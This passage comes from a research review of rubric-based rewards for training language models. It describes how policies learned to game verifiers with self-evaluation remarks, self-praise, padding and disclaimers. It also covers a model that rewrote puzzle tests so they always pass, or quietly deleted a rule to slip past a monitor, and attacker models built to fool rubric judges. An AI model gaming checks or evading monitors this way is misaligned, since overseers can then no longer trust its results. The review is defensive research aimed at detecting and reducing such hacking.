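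Across three benchmarks, a judge built on Qwen3-8B averaged 76.4% accuracy without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step, and 85.8% with contrast-based rubrics. Liu and colleagues did not compare contrasts with reference answers, and they trained no policy. Their rubric generator sees the two answers that the judge will compare. A training rubric has to rank answers that the policy hasn't written yet, and rules fitted to one pair may not apply to new answers.

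Rubrics written by contrasting paired answers also reflect the preferences in the labels. If the labels favour long answers, the rubrics may too. Some of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a model supplied the preferences.

### Good and bad rubrics for the same judge

To isolate the effect of rubric quality, *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) gave the same judge different rubrics for the same pairs of answers. The paper calls the judge a verifier, but it chooses between whole answers. The pairs came from the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse answer in each pair is the more polished one.

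A small model wrote five rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated each one from 1 to 5. The researchers counted ratings of 4 or 5 as high quality and 1 or 2 as low, and kept 300 pairs with at least one rubric of each kind. They ran the experiment with two judges, each trained from the model that wrote its rubrics.

| Rubric | Accuracy, Tulu3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
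| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A low-quality rubric was clearly worse than no rubric, while a random one made little difference. In a separate test, most rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence.

Part of the effect may come from how the rubrics were rated. GPT-5 saw both answers when it rated a rubric. Its instructions didn't mark the preferred answer, but a strong model can often work out which one is better. The instructions also reserved the lowest rating for rubrics that would lead to incorrect judgments, so a low rating was partly a prediction that the judge would choose wrongly.

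A rubric can also give away the solution. For a maths problem whose answer is 72, the criterion in one rubric was whether the response gave 72 or an incorrect value such as 120. The judge only had to match a number, so the rubric's quality depended on whether its generator had solved the problem.

A blind count of faults avoids some of this circularity. The researchers read 80 rubrics from Qwen3-8B and 80 from a copy trained to write rubrics that help the judge, without knowing which model had written each one. Of the original model's rubrics, 35% had no faults, about 34% were too vague, 26% contained irrelevant criteria and 21% left out a key requirement. Training raised the fault-free share to 52.5%, but it also raised the share with requirements beyond the prompt's, from 12.5% to 18.8%.

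Kawabata and Sugawara also trained the judge to ignore rubrics it classified as misleading. As the share of low-quality rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of an ordinary Qwen3 judge fell from 73% to 52%, while the trained judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. In ordinary rubric training, verifiers must apply whatever criteria they receive, even misleading ones.

### Missing, redundant and misaligned criteria

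Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, describe three main faults: rubrics miss important qualities, repeat themselves, or contain misaligned criteria, which favour the worse answer. They use a simple model to show why repetition matters. Suppose a rubric has $m$ equally weighted criteria, and each favours the better answer by $\mu$ on average, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise in any two criteria has correlation $\rho$, the chance of choosing the worse answer is at most

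$$\exp\left(-\frac{m\,\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

With no correlation, every added criterion lowers this limit. With a correlation of 0.2, 30 criteria are equivalent to only 30/6.8, or about 4.4, independent ones, and no number of criteria is equivalent to more than five. Misaligned criteria make this worse by reducing the average $\mu$. In training, overlapping criteria also let a policy collect the weight of several criteria with one piece of content.

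On JudgeBench, which contains difficult pairs of answers in subjects such as maths and coding, rubrics written from the prompt alone cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. This is worse than guessing, perhaps partly because coarse criteria often produce ties. Rubrics written with sample answers raised accuracy from the same 55.6% to 66.8%. But on a set of people's choices between chatbot answers, rubrics written with sample answers did slightly worse than no rubric, at 64.7% against 67.1%.

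Shen and colleagues then refined the rubrics by splitting any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers met, since it was probably too broad. They also filtered out redundant and misaligned criteria and gave less weight to correlated ones. With these changes, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% in matching people's choices. The adjusted weights account for 3.3 points of the JudgeBench result, but the ablations don't separate the effect of the filters from that of the finer criteria. Results in *RubricRAG* (2026) suggest that finer criteria do help, since human-written rubrics for individual questions identified the better answer more often than coarser ones did.

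The filter for misaligned criteria uses a stronger model in place of human judgment, removing any criterion that favours answers from Llama3-8B over answers from GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues warn that this can fail where people prefer caution or brevity. The choice of sample answers mattered even more than the weights. When Llama3.1-8B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of the two models supplying the answers, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 60.3%.

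Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, automate the refinement further. They draft five rubrics and calculate an edge for each criterion $c$:

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of stronger model's answers} - \text{pass rate of weaker model's answers}$$

The method starts with the draft that has the highest average edge, adds criteria, and then removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10. If 80% of the stronger model's answers and all of the weaker model's meet a criterion, its edge is −0.20, so it is removed. This rule could remove a sensible criterion on brevity because the stronger model writes longer answers.

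To find missing criteria, a model writes deliberately bad answers with faults the rubric might miss. A reviewer model, which sees only the task and the answer, lists the defects, and another model call turns any that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. If a rubric lacks criteria that check for the absence of a fault, this fixes the problem more directly than reweighting the existing criteria.

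Rubricon's scores agreed with scores from expert-written rubrics 9% better than those of the best competing method. A policy trained on its rubrics also scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from Shen and colleagues' method. Both tests use expert rubrics as the standard, so neither would reveal a quality that both Rubricon and the experts left out.

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) showed that plausible rubric wording can shift a judge's preferences, so the effect of even a sound criterion depends on its phrasing.

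### Three generators and a human revision

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written by three models with a version that people had revised. The rubrics were for training agents, which are models that act through software tools. A typical criterion requires or forbids a call to a particular tool. Programs check every kind of criterion except whether the agent refused, so marking errors have little effect on the comparison.

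On 200 tasks, rubrics written by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B produced broadly similar scores for the same behaviour. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter. Loye and colleagues suggest that the revisers mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or loosely specified. If the revisers were right, all three models tended to write lenient rubrics, and merging their rubrics, as RubricHub does, would not remove that leniency.

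GPT-5.1 came closest to the human revision, with an average difference of 0.115. On a similar measure, five sets of rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote for the same tasks differed from each other by 0.120. Running the generator again may therefore change scores about as much as human revision does, though human revision mostly made the rubrics stricter. Loye and colleagues compared only the scores, so it is unclear whether training on the stricter rubrics would produce a safer agent.

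### From the rubric to the policy

Studies that retrained a policy with different rubrics give more direct evidence about training. When Li and colleagues replaced the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions with ones from the RubricHub procedure, the trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The choice of rubrics therefore matters a great deal, at least when performance is measured with another set of rubrics.

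Shen and colleagues found that unrefined rubrics can also do harm. They trained two policies on everyday chat prompts with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier and tested them on BiGGen Bench, which has its own criteria for each prompt.

| Rubrics used in training | Qwen3-4B, overall | Qwen3-4B, safety | Llama3.1-8B, overall | Llama3.1-8B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
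| Written with sample answers | 79.2 | 71.1 | 66.9 | 61.0 |
| Refined | 82.8 | 79.5 | 71.1 | 70.9 |

The unrefined rubrics lowered Llama's safety score by 9 points but barely changed its overall score. The verifier was the same throughout, so the difference between the last two rows comes from the rubrics, although the scores don't show which criteria were responsible. Shen and colleagues also report that refined rubrics raised Qwen's training reward by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for other rubrics. That is much weaker evidence, because each policy was rewarded under its own rubrics, and reward hacking also raises the proxy reward.

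Experiments have separately tested whether generators produce faulty rubrics, whether faulty rubrics mislead judges, and whether different rubrics produce different policies. The evidence on judges comes from choices between whole answers, so applying it to verifiers that mark one criterion at a time is partly an inference.

No study here traced a habit all the way from the rubric generator to the trained policy, though the evidence on disclaimers comes closest. RubricHub's instructions include a request for criteria on cautions and referrals to professionals, and the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on its rubrics met far more of the disclaimer criteria than the base model did. That request probably contributed to the extra disclaimers, but nobody has tested this by removing it and retraining the policy.

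## Changing the criteria during training

A policy that ends every answer with advice to see a doctor earns marks on many of RubricHub's medical prompts, and each training step strengthens the habit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that this repetition makes a fixed rubric easy to exploit. General criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts, so a policy can earn those marks by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* compares this to overfitting, because the policy fits one fixed estimate of what a good answer is.

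### Hiding part of the rubric

At each training step, Yang and colleagues drop a random share of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but always keep at least three, and calculate the reward from those that remain. The verifier still marks every criterion in a single call, so the method requires no extra grading compute. All evaluation uses the full rubric.

All the answers to a prompt have to be graded on the same criteria. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria. Answer A meets five of them, and Answer B meets only three of those five. If each answer were graded on its own random selection of three criteria, A's might include the one it fails, giving it 2/3, while B's might be exactly the three it meets, giving it 3/3. GRPO would then reinforce the worse answer. With one shared selection, A can never score below B, because A meets every criterion that B meets.

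Dropout doesn't change which answers training favours on average. Let $u_i$ be answer $i$'s weighted lead over its group's average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\,u_i^{\text{full}}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Here $u_i^{\text{full}}$ is the lead under the full rubric, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_{k,i}$ is the difference between the answer's mark on that criterion and the group's average mark. The first equation only shrinks every lead by the same factor. The second makes a lead noisier when it depends on a single heavily weighted criterion.

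For example, suppose two answers each lead their group's average score by 5 points. The first leads because it meets one criterion of weight 10 that half the group meets, and the second because it meets ten criteria of weight 1, each met by half the group. If half the criteria are dropped at each step, both leads average 2.5. But the first answer's lead is either 5 or 0 at any given step, while the second's usually stays between about 1.7 and 3.3. The model should therefore learn a shortcut tied to one criterion more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

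The same reasoning suggests that changing the criteria would do little to discourage long answers that touch on every subject. Such answers can score higher on most criteria at once, especially with a lenient verifier such as GPT-4o-mini, so they would keep their advantage under almost any selection of criteria.

### Repeated requirements

Dropping criteria one at a time works poorly when several of them reward the same content. For example, one RubricHub rubric covers the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires the answer to say that the injury is much less common after age 5 and very rare after 7. Another requires it to explain that the incidence falls sharply after about 5. A third requires a separate section, titled "Upper Age Limit", that repeats the first point. Dropping only one of the three leaves two that reward nearly the same sentence.

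If $r$ criteria express one requirement and each drops out independently with probability $f$, the chance that the requirement disappears completely is

$$f^r$$

If three similar criteria cover a requirement and each is dropped independently at a rate $f$ of 50%, the requirement disappears with probability 12.5%. (The actual method drops a fixed number of criteria, which makes the probability 10% for this rubric of 16.) Block Dropout instead drops or keeps similar criteria together as a block, so the requirement disappears with probability $f$, or 50%.

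Yang and colleagues group the criteria into blocks before training, using a model that measures how similar two texts are. The measure is imprecise. In a rubric about rolling a die, it put the criteria for listing the six outcomes and using correct terminology in the same block, although they are separate requirements.

### Better late scores, similar peaks

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each policy's answers to test questions. The medical questions came from the hard subset of HealthBench, and the science questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. RubricHub's science prompts also come from ResearchQA, so the reported science scores cover only the 368 test questions that are not in the training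 data.

In the 8B medical run without dropout, Claude's score for the answers peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The decline was much steeper in science, where Claude's score dropped from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The table shows Claude's scores, where "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and dropout rate | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
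|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 8B, 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| 8B, 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, none | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 4B, 30% | 28.0% | 23.9% | 62.6% | 47.0% |
| 4B, 50% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 63.4% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, none | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 1.7B, 30% | 20.1% | 18.0% | 53.6% | 36.8% |
| 1.7B, 50% | 19.8% | 16.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

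For the 8B policy, 50% dropout raised the late score by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Peak scores changed much less, and scores still declined after the peak. In science, the decline was 16.4 points with dropout and 21.5 without it. When Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the training data, the policies trained with dropout continued to score higher.

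Most of the undeserved credit also remained. At step 600, the share of medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met but Claude did not was 41.5% without dropout and 37.9% with 50% dropout. The improvement was largest on criteria that require some substance. In science, for instance, Claude marked 55.9% of the criteria asking for a comparison as met, up from 41.9%.

The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained almost every configuration once, but they trained the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run had a late score of 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other had 23.1%, about the same as with no dropout. The 8B medical policy's late scores also varied unevenly with the dropout rate, from 29.2% at 30% dropout to 28.5% at 40% and 30.1% at 50%. At 60%, the score fell to 27.7%, slightly below the run without dropout, perhaps because too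 few criteria remained to cover what mattered. The science results are stronger evidence because dropout helped in all six comparisons and the gains were larger.

The evidence for Block Dropout has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues report that it beat ordinary dropout in both fields at every size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from comparing a block run that scored 25.9% with the weaker of the two ordinary runs just described. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout, at 25.1% against 26.2%.

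Yang and colleagues measured quality with a model that applied written criteria, and no person or rubric-free judge compared the answers. They did read some of the late answers from the runs without dropout, and found repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, all of these answers reached the length limit. A length penalty like the one Goel and colleagues used for research plans might have prevented part of this decline, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one.

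### Would stopping early do as well?

Dropout slows reward hacking but doesn't stop it, so a developer might do as well by ending training sooner. In these runs, stopping at the right step without dropout would have been better than continuing to train with it. The 8B medical policy scored 31.2% at its best checkpoint without dropout and 30.1% late in training with 50% dropout. In science, the corresponding scores were 67.5% and 57.4%. Choosing the best of about thirty checkpoints inflates the peak score slightly, but not by enough to explain the 10-point gap in science.

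A developer would need a way to find the peak, because the score GPT-4o-mini gives keeps rising past it. Periodic tests with a stronger grader would work, and they cost far less than using that grader on every training answer. The self-internalization gap that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed needs no outside grader.

Dropout still reduces how much quality is lost by stopping late. This could matter when a policy trains on many kinds of prompts and the quality of its answers peaks at a different step for each. Dropout may also work well with early stopping, since the best science checkpoint with dropout scored 2.3 points higher than the best one without it. Each figure comes from a single run, however.

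*RubricArmor* (2026) also objects that remedies applied during training don't fix the rubric's defects. Dropout, for example, brings a badly worded criterion back unchanged at a later step and doesn't add missing criteria.

### Criteria against known tricks

The simplest fix is to watch for a trick and write a criterion against it. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early runs, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the verifier. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One required an answer free of clutter such as long self-evaluation, and the other required a complete answer whose last sentence wasn't cut off. The policy received a reward only if it met every criterion, including these two.

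Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found similar tricks while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, partly on creative and empathetic writing. They examined answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a separate check for two of these types. An answer gets zero reward if it opens by praising the user's question (e.g. "This is a great question") or praises itself anywhere, however good the rest is.

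Self-praise exploits the verifier's errors, and a cut-off answer can exploit a gap in the rubric. Criteria like these can address either problem, but only for tricks that someone has already noticed.

There is little evidence that these changes work. He et al. say that their two criteria fully solved the problem, and illustrate this with one pair of answers to a request for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the criteria, the policy followed most of the jokes with an explanation of how it had met the request, rewrote one joke, and then repeated the whole list more than once. With the criteria, it wrote only the five jokes. Their full training method raised the share of test prompts on which the model met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%, but they give no figures for the same method without the two criteria. Huang et al. report that their check allowed longer, steadier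 training, but they also give no figures.

Adding a rule also doesn't help if the verifier can't apply it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with small judges, a much larger judge kept scoring self-praising refusals highly even after the researchers added rules specifically against them. Huang and colleagues' check is probably easier to apply because it runs separately and looks for particular kinds of sentences.

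### Criteria from the policy's latest answers

Reading old answers reveals a hack only after it has spread. *CARE* (2026) proposes updating the rubric during training by rewriting criteria that have loopholes and adding criteria for new kinds of hacking. It counts an answer as hacked if another answer, called the anchor, has a similar rubric score but is much better. This still requires some way to judge that the anchor is better.

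In 2025, Rezaei and colleagues automated the process of adding criteria. Before each update, their method samples eight pairs of answers to a prompt, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric and scores all the current answers with the expanded rubric.

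This addresses gaps in the rubric rather than verifier failure. Rezaei and colleagues support it with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead an update:

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\right]}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update that a complete rubric would produce, $g_R$ is the update from the existing rubric, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters $\theta$. Adding missing criteria lowers the limit on the error.

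The bound depends on the assumptions that each new criterion belongs in the complete rubric and that the verifier marks it correctly. Neither is certain, because o3-mini selects which differences earn credit. In Rezaei and colleagues' example about testing for carbon dioxide, the addition they wanted to reward was false. A criterion based on it would have trained the policy to make an error that the original rubric did not address.

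They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 3,400 prompts with human-written rubrics, and report improvements of up to 8% over training with those rubrics alone. The tests included public benchmarks and held-out prompts whose rubrics contained none of the criteria o3-mini had added, so the policy couldn't do well on those prompts just by meeting the added criteria. One of the benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, has an answer key. On the other benchmarks, the judges were mostly models. A better final score also doesn't by itself show that the policy hacked less during training.

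### Program checks for individual criteria

New criteria don't help if the verifier misapplies them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use programs for part of the marking. They trained a Qwen model to answer questions about images. Many of these questions have a checkable final answer but also require correct observations and reasoning.

If a criterion concerns a value, such as a time or a number, a language model copies the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that instead. A model judge grades the other criteria using a written reference, without the image. If it had the image, it could work out the solution itself and give credit for something that isn't in the answer, as GPT-4o-mini gave credit for implied medical facts. Failing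 any essential criterion reduces the reward to zero, so extra details can't make up for it.

The language model may only extract a value, not judge whether the criterion is met. Otherwise a rubric writer could turn a complicated criterion into a yes-or-no question, have the model answer it, and use a program to check for "yes". The program would add nothing, since the model would still be making the judgment.

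This approach reduces verifier failure, but it can't supply a missing criterion, and it can't check many medical criteria. For the question about headaches, a program could compare a stated painkiller dose with the safe maximum, but it couldn't easily check whether the answer explains the warning signs well enough for a patient to act on them.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on checkable tasks, using three sets of training data. The average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7 with the first set, from 76.4 to 78.1 with the second, and from 77.4 to 78.2 with the third. These gains come from the whole method, including the extra criteria, so they don't isolate the effect of the program checks. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint by its average score on the same benchmarks, though they did so for both methods. From their audits of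 the reward, which bear more directly on hacking, they report that program checks and hiding information from the graders both reduced undeserved credit for failed answers.

### Removing what a policy learned from hacks

Penalising detected hacks can push a policy towards undetected ones. For this reason, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, which instead uses the detector to control which parts of the model learn from a detected hack.

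GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. A monitor flags answers it classifies as hacks. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength, while all other answers update both adapters. After training, the researchers remove the forget adapter. Because the monitor never changes the reward, the policy earns no extra reward for hiding a hack from it. To keep the model working without the forget adapter, the researchers usually also train the retain adapter alone on similar tasks that offer no way to cheat.

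In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code. It had to return both a solution and the function that tested it, so it could cheat by changing the test. The monitor detected every case in which the model substituted a test that always passes, but it missed subtler changes, such as deleting the rule that each number may appear only once. When the researchers penalised the detected hacks, those hacks disappeared, but the model deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers, which a developer relying on the monitor would not have noticed.

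With GRAFT, up to 38% of answers contained the detectable hack during training. Removing the forget adapter cut hacking of every kind almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training when tested on a version that allowed no cheating. When the researchers let all answers update both adapters and then removed one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so the reduction depended on the routing.

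The undetectable hacks never became common, probably because the policy was already earning full reward from the detectable one and would have gained little from finding another. Ward and colleagues warn that GRAFT can fail if what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones. In six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, GRAFT reduced hacking more than the alternatives did, but it often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. The largest test, on a 32-billion-parameter model, used supervised training on recorded examples rather than reinforcement learning, with one run per method.

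None of these experiments used rubrics, and the monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules. Rubric training is also harder for GRAFT because GRAFT treats each answer as a unit. A medical answer can combine sound advice with padding and partly met criteria. If the monitor flags that answer, the forget adapter learns the sound advice along with the rest, and removing the adapter may remove both. GRAFT can also fail when every sampled answer is a hack, since there are no good answers to reinforce. This may have nearly happened in Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, where every answer late in training reached the length limit.

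## Auditing a rubric before it is used

Hiding criteria, adding new ones and routing updates all happen during training, when the policy may already be earning points from a faulty criterion. A team can also check a rubric for faults before training. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for this, developed at Amazon. It applies to reusable rubrics, whose criteria are meant for many prompts, like the principles in a published constitution. Most of the experiments described so far used checklists written for a single prompt, so the audit's figures don't apply directly to those checklists.

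Roy and colleagues treat a rubric and the judge that applies it as one measuring instrument, because the same judge can score the same answer differently if the rubric's wording changes. In their example, a shop accepts returns of electronics within 30 days. If the rubric asks only for a helpful, factual and clear answer, the judge may give a high score to a fluent answer that promises 60 days.

### The four tests

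In the first test, three models vote on whether each criterion is well formed, based on five properties such as measuring only one thing and having clear limits. For one property, the models are told to fail any criterion that requires outside knowledge or fact-checking. This would rule out most criteria against false medical claims, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that their rubrics already had too few of these.

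For the second test, three judges compare the same 500 pairs of answers on each criterion, and Roy and colleagues measure how well the judges agree. They also rerun one judge five times and reword each criterion to see whether the results change.

The third test is whether the rubric helps a judge predict which of two answers people preferred. This test uses up to 3,000 new pairs from each of four preference datasets. Roy and colleagues also check how many of the rubric's criteria apply to a typical prompt.

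The last test measures how easily an answer can score highly while violating a criterion's intent. An attacker model reads the criterion and writes 500 answers meant to do exactly that. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and a third model, the checker, decides whether the high-scoring answers are genuine or exploit the criterion. The Verified Fool Rate for criterion $r$ is

$$\text{VFR}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[J(p_i,x_i,r) \ge \tau]\; V(p_i,x_i,r)$$

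Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $J$ is the judge's score for answer $x_i$ to prompt $p_i$, and $\tau$ is the threshold for a high score, set at 7. $V$ is 1 if the checker labels the answer an exploit and 0 otherwise. If 300 of 500 attempts score at least 7 and the checker labels 180 of those as exploits, the fool rate is 180/500, or 36%.

### No rubric passed every test

Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six automatic methods, including their own. AgentEval writes criteria from a description of the task, while the others derive them from pairs of answers in which the preferred one is marked. The table gives averages over the four datasets. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where perfect agreement is 1 rather than 100.

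| Source of the rubric | Well formed (out of 5) | Agreement between judges | Preferences predicted | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 4.21 | 0.53 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 68.7% | 29.7% |

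None of the six came first on every test. Better-formed criteria didn't necessarily predict preferences better, since AutoRule's were the worst formed but beat the PReMISE rubric by 3 points.

Agreement between judges poorly predicted resistance to attacks. On one dataset of conversations, the judges' agreement on Inverse CAI's criteria was high (0.81), yet 68.7% of the attacks succeeded. One of those criteria is a confident and direct tone. Judges can easily agree that an answer sounds confident even when it is wrong, and such answers are easy for an attacker to write. But high agreement doesn't imply weakness either, because AgentEval had the highest average agreement and the second-lowest fool rate.

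Auto-Rubric's low fool rate is less impressive given that its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets. One criterion concerns encrypting a message with a particular cipher. A criterion that is irrelevant to nearly every question gives an attacker little to exploit, but it would also add little to a training reward.

### Dropping criteria that point the wrong way

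The PReMISE method starts by asking a model how the two answers in each pair differ, then merges the thousands of resulting criteria into about twenty. It tends to keep differences that come up often, whether or not people care about them. For example, many pairs differ in length, but people may prefer the shorter answer only half the time.

The first repair removes such criteria. A judge scores both answers in each pair, and a criterion stays only if the preferred answer scores higher on it in a large enough share of the pairs to which it applies. This raised the average accuracy of predictions from 65.0% to 68.6% across three judges and two ways of asking for the verdict.

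Most of the gain came from UltraFeedback, where it was about 10.5 points, compared with between 1 and 2 points on each of the other datasets. A model supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, so the average makes the evidence that the repair brings a rubric closer to human preferences look much stronger than it is.

The repaired rubric also did no better than no rubric. In five of the six combinations of judge and question format, judges averaged 68.7% without a rubric, 68.5% with the repaired one and 65.1% with the original, so the repair mostly undid harm the original had caused. In the sixth combination, one judge often failed to answer in the required format without a rubric. Including that case lowers the no-rubric average to 67.1% and makes the repaired rubric look helpful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends recording such parsing failures in any audit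 of a judge.

### Rewriting criteria around false passes

The second repair changes a criterion's wording. A model receives examples of correct and incorrect scores for that criterion, including successful attacks, and proposes rewrites using a fixed list of seven operations. Roy and colleagues accept a rewrite only if it lowers the fool rate on held-out examples without reducing the judges' agreement by more than a set amount.

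The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0% when rewrites were not allowed to reduce agreement on those examples, though agreement in the full audit still fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. When rewrites could reduce agreement by any amount, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488. Neither version predicted preferences better than the original. The rewritten rubrics also average 18 criteria instead of 20, so some of the improvement may come from removing criteria.

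For example, a rubric for health questions might include the criterion "The answer gives good safety advice." A judge could give a high score to almost any answer with a cautious tone. Four of the operations would change the criterion as follows.

| Operation | New wording |
|---|---|
| Limit when the criterion applies | Score 0 if the user doesn't describe a symptom. |
| Replace abstract words with something observable | The answer names warning signs that fit the symptom and says how quickly to seek care if they appear. |
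| Say what not to reward | Do not reward general advice to see a doctor. |
| Set a maximum score | Score at most 2 if the advice could delay urgent care. |

The third change targets the disclaimers that Mahmoud and colleagues' policy learned to add. The fourth prevents sound advice elsewhere in an answer from offsetting a dangerous mistake. In GRPO, the zero in the first change would do no harm because every answer to that prompt would receive it.

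Limiting when a criterion applies can also lower the fool rate artificially, because attacks on prompts where it doesn't apply then score 0 but still count as attempts. This probably doesn't explain the improvement on UltraFeedback, where the criteria applied to 57.7% of prompts both before and after the rewrite that allowed no loss of agreement.

Roy and colleagues limit each criterion to 150 words and two anti-gaming clauses so that rewrites don't become long lists of exceptions. The judge still has to apply the new clauses correctly, which in the example would mean identifying which delays are dangerous.

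### What the fool rate leaves out

Even after the rewrite that preserved agreement, more than a third of the attacks succeeded, and a stronger attacker might do better. The measured rate also depends on the checker's accuracy. Three people labelled 42 high-scoring answers. By majority vote, they agreed with 16 of the 22 that the checker had called exploits and found 3 exploits that it had missed. If the checker made the same errors throughout the audit, the true rates would be closer to 40% before the rewrite and 31% after it, but 42 answers are too few to be sure. Roy and colleagues describe the checker as blind to the judge's score, but its printed instructions state that the answer scored at least 7.

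A more serious problem for rubric training is that the checker is instructed to accept a sincere but mediocre answer as genuine rather than as an exploit, even if the judge scored it too highly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly of this kind, such as giving full credit for half of a requirement. A rubric could therefore have a low fool rate and still reward mediocre answers too highly.

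Roy and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of the rubrics, leaving that to future work. A deliberate attack may also be a poor model of training, because a policy can only learn a trick it sometimes produces.

### Which faults a policy finds first

How much this matters is clear from an experiment by Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, who trained a small model on maths problems with a judge as the only source of reward. They measured how often the judge accepted each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the starting policy wrote each kind. They call the product the exposure:

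$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat{p}\,q$$

A trick earns about $N\hat{p}q$ rewards per training step, where $N$ is the number of answers per step (256), $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that use the trick and $q$ is the chance that the judge accepts such an answer. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.5% of answers earns about 1.2 rewards per step. One that works 60% of the time and appears in 4% of answers earns about 6.1, so training should reinforce it sooner.

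The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick with the highest exposure spread first in all 12, while the trick the judge accepted most often spread first in only 6. However, the setting was artificial. The tricks were so rare in the original model's answers (19 in 174,760) that Lyu and colleagues had to teach them to the policy before reinforcement learning began.

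When the researchers repeated two runs and rejected the trick that had spread first, another trick replaced it, delaying the first exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Rewriting one criterion may likewise lead a policy to exploit another weakness. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where good answers were rare and an accepted trick therefore received a larger advantage.

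### Testing the reward on edited answers

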